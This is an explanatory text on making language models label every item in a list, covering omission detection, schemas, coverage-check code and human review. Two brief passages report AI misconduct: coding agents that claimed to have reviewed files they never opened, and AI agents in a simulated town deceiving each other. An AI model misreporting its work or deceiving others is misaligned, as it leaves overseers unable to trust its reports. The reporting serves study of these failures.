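The examples in a prompt also affect how many labels a model gives each item. Ma and colleagues varied how many of a prompt's ten examples had several labels, and the share of answers with several labels roughly tracked the share of such examples. A prompt with only single-label examples can therefore lead a model to give one label, even if the instructions allow more.

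### Choosing a rule for overlapping items

Four common rules treat the cocktail restaurant differently:

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One label field per item | Restaurant or bar | The choice may be arbitrary and change between runs |
| Tie-break rule | Restaurant, because it serves full meals | Someone has to anticipate the overlap |
| Primary and secondary label | Restaurant, also bar | The number of secondary labels depends on the prompt |
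| "Unclear" category | Unclear | Models may use it too much or too little |

A schema can enforce a single label field, which prevents double assignment but doesn't settle which category to use when several fit. Double assignment can also be a smaller problem than missing items. In the car catalogues, only 1% of features were in several clusters, while 40% were in none. A single field makes most sense when few items fit several categories or when it matters little which one is chosen.

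A tie-break rule makes the choice explicit, like the rule that bills on abortion belong under civil rights. It has to give the same answer however the item is worded, which is hard to ensure. One of Choo and Hong's abstract patterns makes the cause dominant when X leads to Y. Another makes X dominant when X is worse because of Y, even though Y is the cause. "Frequent alarms disrupt patient care" would therefore go under technology, while "patient care is worse because of frequent alarms" could go under organization. A third pattern makes an obstacle dominant over the goal it blocks. That would put the comment about mobile access under organization, but the paper's own example of an Enum-First answer makes technology dominant. Testing a rule on reworded versions of the same items would expose such conflicts.

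If each item has a primary and a secondary label, the city guide can count items by their primary label and use both labels for its search filters. However, a second label complicates measuring agreement because it makes chance matches more likely. If ten categories are equally common and two people each choose one at random, they agree 10% of the time. If each chooses two, they have at least one in common 38% of the time. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which allows up to two labels per document, therefore uses a version of kappa that takes the number of labels into account when estimating chance agreement.

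An "unclear" category keeps doubtful items from being mixed in with the rest, provided the prompt defines when to use it. "Other" is for items that fit no category, so it does not suit the cocktail restaurant, which fits two. Models also differ greatly in how often they use such categories. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people put 291 of 500 Bengali social media posts under "Other". Claude put 169 there, Gemini 390, ChatGPT 427 and Grok 441, which left 59 posts for the seven specific topics in Grok's case.

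The guide's prompt could also combine the rules: "Give each business one primary label. A place that serves full meals is a restaurant, even if it has a bar. Add a secondary label only if people also go there for that purpose alone. Use 'unclear' as the primary label if the description doesn't show what the place offers." The cocktail restaurant then counts once, as a restaurant, and still appears when someone searches for a bar.

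## Can a model notice what is missing?

A model that leaves out an item, or a label that an item needed, could fix the mistake if it noticed the gap when asked to check its work. Models are fairly good at finding entries that don't belong in a list, but much worse at noticing missing ones.

### Reviewing answer keys

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested whether a model can notice missing items, using answer keys for 240 vocabulary questions. Each question gave a definition and an example sentence, and its key listed the words with that meaning in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. The reviewing model received every key in three versions: one complete and correct, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. It then listed the words it would remove and those it would add.

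The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. The last two columns give the average number of changes the model proposed to keys that needed none.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Needless removals per key | Needless additions per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
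| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The smallest model caught wrong words seven times as often as it found missing ones. The largest found more of the missing words, mainly because it suggested many more words. Accepting all its suggestions would recover, on average, fewer than one of the two missing words per key and probably add several wrong ones.

The needless removals also make the 70.6% less impressive. The keys held only three to eight words, and Qwen2.5-7B proposed deleting about two correct words from the average key. A reviewer that deletes so many words will remove many of the incorrect ones by chance.

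### Why false alarms have to be subtracted

To correct for this, the researchers calculated

adjusted detection = D − F

where D is the rate at which the reviewer caught the planted errors, and F is the rate at which it proposed the same kind of change to a correct key. A reviewer that suggests additions to every key may find many missing words, but its suggestions don't help anyone tell an incomplete key from a complete one.

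They applied the correction to GPT-5.1, which reviewed the synonym keys and keys for an easier task. In that task, the model saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and the key was supposed to contain every word that satisfied the rule. The reviewer could find any missing word just by going through the list.

| | Word lists, wrong words | Word lists, missing words | Synonyms, wrong words | Synonyms, missing words |
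|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught (D) | 0.943 | 0.636 | 0.858 | 0.569 |
| False alarms (F) | 0.640 | 0.544 | 0.654 | 0.842 |
| Adjusted | 0.303 | 0.092 | 0.204 | −0.273 |
| 95% interval | 0.215 to 0.395 | −0.013 to 0.197 | 0.133 to 0.273 | −0.337 to −0.208 |

GPT-5.1 looks far more balanced than the small Qwen model before the correction. After the correction, its word-list score for missing words is only 0.092, and the interval includes zero, so the difference from the false-alarm rate could be due to chance. An earlier run of the same test gave 0.276 for wrong words and 0.039 for missing ones.

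The subtraction is rather strict, though, because any needless addition counts as a false alarm, while a catch requires the model to name a word that was actually removed. GPT-5.1 often did name the right word, so it can sometimes find what is missing, but its low adjusted score means that a suggested addition is weak evidence that a key is incomplete. The negative score for synonyms is also less reliable than the others, because WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms and suggesting one of them counts as a false alarm.

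If reviewers mostly delete entries, repeated review should make lists shorter without making them more complete. The researchers saw signs of this in a system that produced 43,227 school test questions and used a model to review the draft answer keys. From one round of review to the next, wrong entries became rarer and omissions more common. Among the faulty keys for fill-in questions, 316 had omissions and 33 had wrong entries. An automated grader had diagnosed these errors, but when it graded the same questions again, it repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts. It is plausible that omissions outnumbered wrong entries, but the ratio of about ten to one is unreliable.

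### AbsenceBench: a text and a shortened copy

In a sorting task, the model can compare its answer with the full list of items. The benchmark by Fu and colleagues is closer to this situation because the model sees both the complete original and a shortened copy. Its 4,302 cases are poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. Each copy lacks about 10% of the lines, and the model has to list the missing ones. The score is F1, so a model can't do well by listing every line of the original.

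| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. On missing lines of poetry, they scored between 30.2 and 73.5. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem, and lines from a similar poem would have been a fairer test.

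Models also scored worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that long gaps are easier because the model can copy several missing lines in a row. Part of the effect may come from the score itself. A model that finds every missing line but always names five extra ones gets an F1 of 0.95 when 50 lines are missing and 0.67 when five are missing. Whichever explanation is right, the result suggests that models may do poorly at finding the one item missing from a long sort.

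All the models in the table are old, and the website for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) still shows only models from 2025 at the top of its ranking. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent rerun, in which a coding agent rebuilt the test from a description. One newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, also from 2025, nearly solved two of the three parts, scoring 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code changes it scored 23.4 with one version of the agent's test program and 44.7 with another. This gap suggests that low scores on this part depend heavily on details of the test. Nobody seems to have published scores for models released in 2026.

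### What attention does with a gap

The way attention sets its weights fits the suspicion of Fu and colleagues that a gap gives it nothing to attend to. A part of the model called an attention head scores how relevant each earlier token is and turns the scores into weights. For a token with score s, the weight is

exp(s) ÷ the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) points out that an attention head's weights always add up to one, even when no token is relevant. If there are three tokens and all score −10, each gets a third of the weight, just as if all three had scored +10. When a relevant line is missing, all the weight therefore goes to text that is there.

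A model can still represent the absence of a specific word. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature inside a model that certain tokens activate. If the word "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from those tokens and suppresses the feature. An active feature therefore indicates, among other things, that "twitter" is absent. But the model has learned to respond to that particular word, whereas the question "is anything missing?" doesn't specify what to look for.

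The main evidence for the attention explanation is the effect of placeholders. Putting the words "missing line" in every gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3. But placeholders also reveal how many gaps there are and where, which would help a human reader just as much, so the experiment can't show that attention is the cause.

A medical study gives better evidence that models need something specific to look for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed only by one error and tried eight designs for the checking model. The models scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt,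 taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically all failed to make the models usable for detecting missing facts.

It did help to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. Using separate calls for these steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the faulty notes, especially when the removed fact was also mentioned elsewhere. People miss many errors too, but apparently not omissions in particular. In another study, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors checking draft messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

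### Open sets and known lists

Sorting has a big advantage over checking a clinical note, because the list of things to look for already exists. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* gives an argument for why this matters so much. Suppose a model lists "glad" and "cheerful" as words for happy, and the reviewer has a perfect dictionary that shows whether any given word belongs. The complete set could be just these two words, or it could also include "jovial". Looking up "glad" and "cheerful" gives the same results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the reviewer has to think of looking up "jovial", and the first model may have missed the word because it failed to think of it.

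A wrong word, by contrast, is already on the list, so the reviewer can find it by looking it up. To prove that nothing is missing, the reviewer would have to look up every word that isn't on the list. A reviewer who knew how many words there should be could tell that one was missing, but not which one. This limit is logical and applies to people too. A good reviewer can't be certain that the list is complete, but may still happen to think of the missing word.

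The limit disappears when someone sorts a known list. Removing the messages in the shop's first output from the ten in its input leaves message 6. If none were left, the output would certainly contain every message. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve their whole benchmark in time proportional to the length of the text.

Code can only confirm whether an item appears. It can't determine whether message 7 should also have been under delivery, because that requires judgement. But if the categories are fixed, a program can prompt the model about every pair of message and category separately, as Cascade-LLM did with nouns. Every pair then gets an answer, though some may be wrong.

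### Longer answers and repeated attempts

A document can contain a fixed set of items that nobody has listed yet, such as the control components that Chen and Fleming asked models to find in 100 patents. Allowing a longer answer helps a model that runs out of space, but not one that stops early because it can't detect that its list is incomplete. Chen and Fleming add that a model reviewing the finished answer assesses only the items in it, so it can't be relied on to add the missing ones.

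They recommend asking several times and merging the answers. If each attempt finds a component with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^m

One request found 65.6% of the components on average. If each request's misses were independent, four requests together would find 98.6%, but they found 92.1%. Models evidently tended to miss the same components each time, and more attempts would help less and less with those. Merging also collects wrong entries from every attempt, so the method adds a round in which the model votes on each candidate.

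A similar method failed in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. The researchers asked a model for a set ten times at a temperature of 0.9, merged the answers and had the same model judge each candidate. Compared with a single answer, this lowered F1 from 0.229 to 0.210 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.168 to 0.143 for the 72B version. Even the merged lists contained at most 55% of the right words. These scores appear to come from the synonym task, where the model has to recall the words. The patents were in the prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The judging step was also weak, because the model often couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

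### Stronger models and models that can run code

These are mostly older models, and the newer ones in the answer-key experiments normally ran without reasoning. With reasoning, the newer models largely overcome the problem for known lists. When GPT-5.1 had to write the key for a 15-word list itself, its F1 was 0.673 without reasoning and 0.976 with a low level of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.881 to 0.964. Both came close to their scores when judging one word at a time, 0.984 and 0.999. Reasoning lets a model go through the words individually before it answers, so it no longer has to pick out the whole set in one pass.

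But fifteen words is a short list, and going through a long one takes a lot of text. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, reasoning improved the scores of two models by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens per answer, more than the average input of 5,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that the models were writing out the original again to find the gaps.

Reasoning is also less dependable when there is no simple rule to apply to each candidate. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models wrote tests for computer programs and were scored on how well the tests separated correct programs from faulty ones. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.650 to 0.864, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.558 to 0.477, a drop that could be due to chance.

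Current models still often fail to notice that something is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images from which an essential part of an object had been edited out. The models recognized that the part was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of the images, compared with 97.6% for human annotators. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2%. The models often missed the absence even though the question named the part. On the unedited images, all nine were right at least 94.2% of the time. Images are very different from lists of messages, so the result is little evidence about sorting.

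Using code answers the objection better than using a stronger model. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got an F1 of only 0.259 when it listed the words that satisfied a rule, but 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short Python function and a computer applied it to the list. The prompt stated the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code. Comparing two lists of message numbers is just as easy to program, and any current model that can run code should be able to do it.

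The model has to run the comparison, though, and on the right lists. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested could run commands, yet they often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. If the comparison is part of the program that calls the model, it runs every time, regardless of what the model does.

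## Checking coverage in code and sending leftovers to people

A program that calls a model can compare the input with the output every time, but it also needs a way to handle gaps. It can prevent some with a schema, ask the model again about others, and pass the rest to a person.

### What a schema can guarantee

A model can normally end its answer at any point, even if item 6 has no label yet. Constrained decoding prevents this by checking, before each token is generated, which tokens could still lead to an answer that fits the schema and blocking all the others (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*).

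How much this helps depends on the schema. Many programs ask for a list of entries, each with an identifier and a label. The schema can limit both to allowed values and fix the length of the list at 25, but a list with message 7 twice and message 6 missing would still fit. An object with one required key per message rules this out. For three messages, the schema looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
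  "properties": {
    "m5": {"enum": ["billing", "delivery", "returns", "none"]},
    "m6": {"enum": ["billing", "delivery", "returns", "none"]},
    "m7": {"enum": ["billing", "delivery", "returns", "none"]}
  },
  "required": ["m5", "m6", "m7"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each "enum" lists the allowed labels, "required" makes every key compulsory, and the last setting forbids any other key. If the decoder writes the keys in order, it allows only the key m6 after the label for m5. It also blocks the closing brace until m7 has a label.

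| Failure | List of entries | Object with required keys |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | Possible | Ruled out |
| Item with two labels | Possible | Ruled out |
| Invented item | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Out-of-set label | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Wrong label | Possible | Possible |

The program has to write a new schema for every batch, which is easy because the identifiers are available before it calls the model. Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that JSON Schema cannot express some checks, such as whether a name in one part of an answer also appears in another. This is a problem when the model makes up the identifiers as it writes, but not when the program supplies them.

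Constrained decoding guarantees that every key is present only if the answer is complete, and a length limit can still cut the answer off before the last key. It also forces the model to label messages it would otherwise have skipped, and those labels can be guesses. The allowed labels should therefore include "none" for messages that fit no category and perhaps "unclear" for doubtful ones.

The software may not support the whole schema either. Geng and colleagues tested six systems on a collection of nearly 10,000 schemas, mostly from real applications. They measured how many schemas each system accepted and how many of those actually led to valid output:

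compliance rate = schemas with valid output ÷ schemas accepted

OpenAI's and Google's systems produced valid output for fewer schemas than the open-source ones on nearly every dataset, but they complied very reliably with the schemas they accepted. Rejecting a schema is safer than accepting it and enforcing only part of it, because a program can respond to a rejection by simplifying the schema or splitting the batch, while partial enforcement may produce an incomplete answer without any error. Among the open-source systems, Outlines often ran out of time on features that a sorting schema might need, such as "enum" and limits on the length of a list. Outlines took between 40 seconds and ten minutes on some of them.

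These results are nearly two years old, and providers change what they support. Before a large job, it makes sense to send one full-sized batch with the real schema and check the answer in code.

Constrained decoding can speed up generation. Guidance, one of the six systems, fills in text that the schema already determines without running the model for each token. On five datasets, this cut the median time per token from 15–17 milliseconds to 6–9, while two other systems were slower than the model alone. The Guidance project itself published the benchmark. When a model sorts items, the schema determines nearly everything in the answer except the labels, so this could save a lot of time.

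### Schemas that appear only in the prompt

Many programs describe the schema in the prompt, check the answer afterwards and ask again if it fails, instead of using constrained decoding. Verma tested this approach in August 2026 with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to identify the people, places or things in a question, gather facts about them and write an answer. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed the check. The failure rate was 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which accounted for 878 of the failures.

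The most common failure, with 681 cases, was that the model put its JSON inside a Markdown code block, which begins with three backticks that a JSON parser can't read. Removing the backticks takes one line of code, but only 48% of these answers then passed. Nearly all the others also broke a length limit.

Badly formed identifiers caused most of the failures of the three GPT-5.6 models. The rules required every identifier to start with a letter, but one model named a street address "888_7th_avenue". A sorting program avoids this problem by assigning the identifiers itself. It also doesn't need free text with length limits, so answers that contain only labels would probably fail less often.

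### Why counting the labels is not enough

*Bulk prompts*, a chapter of an online newsroom course, teaches readers to classify the businesses that California political campaigns have paid. Its program sends ten names at a time to Llama 3.3 70B and asks for a plain list of labels, each of which is restaurant, bar, hotel or other. It then matches the labels to the names by position.

The chapter's first version, which sorts sports teams, does not check the number of labels. It joins the names and labels with Python's zip function, which stops at the end of the shorter list. If the model returns nine labels for ten names, the labels after the gap shift, as in the list of 25 tweets, and the tenth name disappears from the results without an error.

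The chapter then adds a check that both lists have the same length. This catches a single missing label, but not a missing label together with an extra one. Shifted labels would be hard to spot by eye, because the model labelled 65 of the 100 businesses in the chapter's sample "other".

The course's program also reruns the whole batch after an error. If the second attempt fails, the program stops and loses the results of earlier batches, which it has kept only in memory. If the model dropped 2% of labels independently, 18% of batches of ten would have an error and 3.3% would fail twice. A job with 100 batches would have a 97% chance of stopping before the end. The failure is at least visible, but it makes the program unsuitable for long lists.

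### The coverage check, step by step

A more reliable program compares identifiers, keeps every valid label and asks again only about the items that still need one:

```
allowed = {billing, delivery, returns, none, unclear}
items   = table of identifier -> text        # m0001, m0002, ...
result  = empty table of identifier -> label
pending = all identifiers in items

repeat at most 3 times, while pending is not empty:
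    split pending into batches of up to 25
    for each batch:
        answer = ask the model to label the batch
        save the raw answer
        if the call failed or the answer is unreadable:
            go to the next batch             # its items stay pending

        entries  = every (identifier, label) pair in the answer
        missing  = identifiers in batch but not in entries
        repeated = identifiers that occur more than once in entries
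        invented = identifiers in entries but not in batch
        log missing, repeated and invented

        for each identifier in batch, except missing and repeated:
            if its label is in allowed:
                result[identifier] = its label
                remove the identifier from pending

leftovers = pending
send leftovers to a person, with the log
stop with an error unless every identifier is in
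    either result or leftovers, and none is in both
```

The first answer for the shop's ten messages left out message 6 and put message 7 under both billing and delivery. The program would accept the other eight labels and send a second request with only messages 6 and 7. If message 7 came back with two labels again, the program would send it to a person, who could decide which department should see it.

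An item stays in the pending list until it has a valid label. A failed call, an unreadable answer, an omission and an out-of-set label all leave it there, so the program doesn't need a separate rule for each. Invented entries need no second request, so the program logs them and leaves them out of the results. The test on the last lines checks for mistakes in the program itself, such as a batch it never sent.

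If a model writes the key "m7" twice in a JSON object, Python's standard parser keeps the last label and discards the first without a warning. To detect the repeat, the program has to collect the pairs before the parser turns them into a dictionary, which Python allows through the optional `object_pairs_hook` argument.

The prompt should also show each text next to its identifier. In *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model whether pairs of texts belonged in the same group. Their first format listed the texts in a separate numbered table and referred to them by number in each pair, and the model got only 8 of 32 made-up test pairs right. When they wrote both texts inside each pair, it got all 32 right.

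### What to ask again, and how often

Rerunning a whole batch because of one faulty entry wastes calls and risks changing good labels. Suppose a program sends 1,000 messages, 25 at a time, and 2% of entries are faulty. The first round takes 40 calls and leaves about 20 messages to resend, which fit in one more call. If the program instead reran every faulty batch until no faults remained, about 40% of the batches in each round would fail and the job would take about 66 calls. With 100 messages per prompt, 87% of batches would contain a fault, and rerunning whole batches would take about 75 calls, compared with 11 for resending only the faulty entries.

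Nie and colleagues used this kind of targeted request. Each prompt contained 32 pairs of texts, and for each pair the model could answer that the texts belonged together, that they belonged apart, or that it was uncertain. The program kept all the valid answers and sent one repair request for entries that were missing or contradicted each other. It accepted "uncertain" as a valid answer, so it didn't ask about those pairs again. If the provider refused a request, the program recorded the pairs in it as unknown.

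This left an average of only 2 to 12 of the 2,560 pairs in each run without a usable answer, depending on the setup. But many of the usable answers were wrong. When the model judged that two texts belonged together, its answer matched the datasets' labels only 42% to 58% of the time. The researchers had chosen pairs near the boundaries between groups, which were harder than average to judge.

More than one retry can be worthwhile when the model has a specific fault to correct. Verma's program allowed three retries and added the error message to each new request. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 tasks on the first attempt, but 240 passed on the second, and 451 had passed by the fourth. In the other 24, the same field was too long in all four attempts.

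The error messages may have been part of the problem. While the backticks were there, the parser reported only that it couldn't read the JSON. Of the 1,101 retry requests, 354 mentioned only this error even though the answer also broke another rule. In 23 of the 24 tasks that never succeeded, the model was told only once that its answer was too long before its attempts ran out. Verma suggests removing the backticks before checking the answer, so that the first error message identifies the real fault, but didn't test whether this would help.

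If a sort leaves items out, a retry could name the missing identifiers or present those items as a new, smaller batch. The smaller batch is probably better, because repairing finished sorts caused new problems in the card-sorting study. It also changes the prompt, which matters at temperature zero because an identical request will usually get the same answer.

### When a failed call counts as "no"

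Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergence World* what can happen when a program cannot record that an item is unlabelled. They built a virtual town where groups of ten AI agents lived for 15 days, and compared groups that ran on different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified all 70,489 logged actions by whether they involved violence, theft, deception or other violations. Each prompt contained 50 actions and an instruction to classify every one.

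When a call failed, the program silently counted all 50 actions in that batch as non-violations. The runs with Claude agents and Grok agents each lost four batches (up to 200 actions), and the run with Gemini agents lost one. The instruction in the prompt could not prevent this, because the program never received an answer.

Up to 450 actions are only 0.6% of the total, but the violations were rare too. The researchers confirmed only four deceptions among the Grok agents and 18 among the Claude agents. Deceptions also came in bursts, because an agent would send the same false claim to several others. The 29 actions flagged in the Claude run came from about six episodes, so one lost batch could hide an entire episode. Akkil and colleagues disclose the lost batches and treat their counts as minimums.

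They also report that the classifier flagged every use of three criminal tools, for punching, stealing and arson. That is hard to reconcile with the lost batches. The Grok agents used these tools in 4.6% of their actions, so 200 lost actions would normally include about nine uses. The check presumably covered only the batches that had worked.

The remedy is to start every item without a label and assign one only when the model gives a valid answer. If 200 actions never get a valid answer, a summary can then count them as unclassified instead of innocent. Nie and colleagues treated their unknown pairs this way, and those pairs had no effect on the clusters.

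### HUGO-CS: sending the riskiest outputs to people

Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, used several kinds of failure to decide what people should do by hand. They searched published articles for experiments on cold spraying, which builds or repairs metal parts by firing powder at them. The model extracted records rather than sorting items, but the program's method of handling failures would work equally well for sorting.

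OpenAI's o4-mini took 2.4 minutes per article, while a person needed 91 minutes on average. The model read 3,347 articles and found 3,366 experiments in 1,074 of them. The program then checked for several signs of possible errors.

The code couldn't read the output for 37 articles. Some answers had misplaced brackets, some had reached the length limit, and some had a friendly opening but no data. People labelled all 37 articles by hand and found 261 experiments in 33 of them. Those 33 averaged about eight experiments each, twice the average for the finished dataset, because long answers were the most likely to be unreadable. Dropping the unreadable answers would therefore have lost some of the articles with the most experiments.

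Other outputs were readable but had missing or unexpected fields. If an unexpected name was at least 80% similar to a missing one, as "Laser_PWR_Value" is to "Laser_Power_Value", the program renamed it. This repaired the outputs for 36 articles with 78 experiments. This matching works for long, distinctive names but would be dangerous for item identifiers. The program could give one message another's label, because "msg017" and "msg018" are 83% similar by a common measure. That measure is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both names.

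After these repairs, 40 articles still had the wrong fields and went to people. Eight contained no eligible experiments, so the researchers removed the 68 experiments the model had reported for them. In the other 32, they relabelled 205 experiments and added 122.

The program also flagged improbable values, such as a porosity close to 100%, and looked for experiments that the model had missed because the results appeared only in figures. This last check had no input list to compare with the output, so a second prompt asked the model how many experiments each article described. People then labelled the articles with the largest gaps between that estimate and the number extracted, with extra weight for rarely reported measurements.

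| Why people labelled the article | Articles | Experiments added | Added per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | 37 | 261 | 7.1 |
| Missing or unexpected fields | 40 | 122 | 3.1 |
| Improbable values | 32 | 54 | 1.7 |
| Experiments probably missed | 69 | 554 | 8.0 |
| Random sample of the rest | 20 | 11 | 0.6 |

The last row shows how well the flags worked. If every article took the average 91 minutes, people recovered one missing experiment for every 13 minutes they spent on the unreadable outputs, but only one for every 165 minutes on the random sample. They labelled 243 articles by hand, which would take about 370 hours at that rate, compared with about 1,700 hours for all 1,124 articles in the dataset.

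The model also made errors in the unflagged articles. It found 69 of the 80 experiments in the random sample, or 86%. In one article, it missed four samples whose hardness appeared only in a figure. The second prompt had revealed the omission, but hardness was the most common measurement in the dataset, so the article's score was far below the threshold for review. A lower threshold would have flagged the article, but people would have had more articles to review. When the input is a known list, code can find every missing item with very little computation, so catching omissions doesn't involve this trade-off.

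### Which labelled items should a person check?

The leftovers go to a person, but most errors are probably among the items with valid labels, and a large job has too many of those to check them all. One way to choose which to check is to label every item more than once and pick the ones whose labels differ between runs. This takes at least one extra call per item. If the job already uses votes across runs to settle some unstable labels, those votes also show which items are unstable.

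Suppose a model labels 10,000 messages and gets 1,000 wrong. A second run gives different labels to 500 of the messages, and half of the first run's labels for those 500 are wrong. Checking the 500 would find 250 errors, compared with about 50 in a random 500, but it would miss the 750 errors that the model repeated. Varying the prompt between runs can expose some of those.

Li (*Old Experience Helps*, 2025) borrowed ways of testing whether labels are reliable from survey research, where people also give careless answers. Three sizes of Llama 3.1, an old model, sorted 816 biomedical papers by whether their main contribution was a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Li then reordered the options or asked what the main contribution was not. About 5% to 25% of the labels changed, depending on the model and the test.

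When a label flipped, the original was not always the better one. For hypotheses, which made up less than a tenth of the papers, the labels that flipped were often more accurate than those that stayed the same. This may be because the models tended to answer "new finding", the most common category, and a change in the prompt sometimes stopped them from doing so. Someone who reviewed only the unstable labels would then miss many errors in the rare categories.

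Li also proposes a reliability score for individual items. A program asks separately about each category whether it fits, reads the probability of "yes" from the model, and scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p is the scaled probability of a category and k is the number of categories, the score R is the sum over all categories of

p × ln(p × k)

The score is 0 if all the categories are equally likely and rises as one of them stands out. Li calls a score of 0.7 or more high, which with three categories corresponds to about 90% for one and 5% for each of the others. Here are four invented examples from the shop:

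| Message | "Yes" for billing | "Yes" for delivery | "Yes" for returns | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My card was declined" | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Charged twice for a lost parcel | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| "It happened again" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "Happy New Year!" | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.73 |

The low scores of the second and third messages are useful, since one message fits two categories and the other is too vague. The last message gets a misleadingly high score. The model assigns a low probability to every category, but scaling raises billing from 4% to 91%. A program should therefore also send an item for review if every unscaled probability is low.

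Li's thresholds apply only to three categories. The highest possible score with k categories is ln(k), which is 0.69 for two, so no item in a yes-or-no task could count as highly reliable. Dividing the score by ln(k) puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of categories. The method also needs one call per category, so 22 categories would take 22 calls per item. It also requires the provider to make the model's probabilities available.

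When a label is rare and has serious consequences, every item given that label may deserve a check. In the virtual town, the model flagged only 81 of the 70,489 actions as deception, so the researchers could compare every one with the town's records. They confirmed 39 as deception and found that 14 were something else. Another 11 were part of experiments that the agents had openly declared, and the remaining 17 had no record to check.

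A reviewer who checks only flagged items won't find deceptions that the model missed, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the remaining labels, as Price and colleagues did. If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 random items, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The rule of thumb is that when no errors are found, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of items checked.

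### Reviewers make mistakes too

A person's label isn't automatically better than the model's. Verma wrote a program to sort failed answers by type of failure, then checked it by labelling some of the answers by hand. Verma agreed with the program in 140 of 144 cases (97%) in the first round, when the screen showed the program's label, but in only 69 of 100 in a second round, when the label was hidden.

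The program had applied its definitions correctly in all 31 of these disagreements. In 18 of them, Verma couldn't tell from reading the answer that a text was over its length limit, which code can check more easily than a person can. The visible label probably contributed to the high agreement in the first round, but the two rounds contained different mixes of failures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the label's effect.

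Reviewers should see the item and the category definitions before they see the model's label. They shouldn't spend time on anything code can check, such as whether a label is on the list.

Human error is another reason to review selectively. Suppose the model mislabels 30 of the 1,000 items whose labels are most stable across runs, and a tired reviewer would mislabel 50. Replacing all the model's labels with the reviewer's would add 20 errors. Among 100 items on which the runs disagree, the model might mislabel 40 and the reviewer 15, so the reviewer would remove 25 errors in a tenth of the time.

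A reviewer's decision can also prevent later mistakes. *Improving prompts*, a chapter from another edition of the newsroom course, lists the businesses that the model and a person categorized differently and looks for a pattern. The model had trouble with names that contained both "bar" and "restaurant", so the chapter adds a rule to the prompt to categorize such businesses as restaurants. The rule covers every similar name in the list, but the revised prompt still has to be tested on new names.
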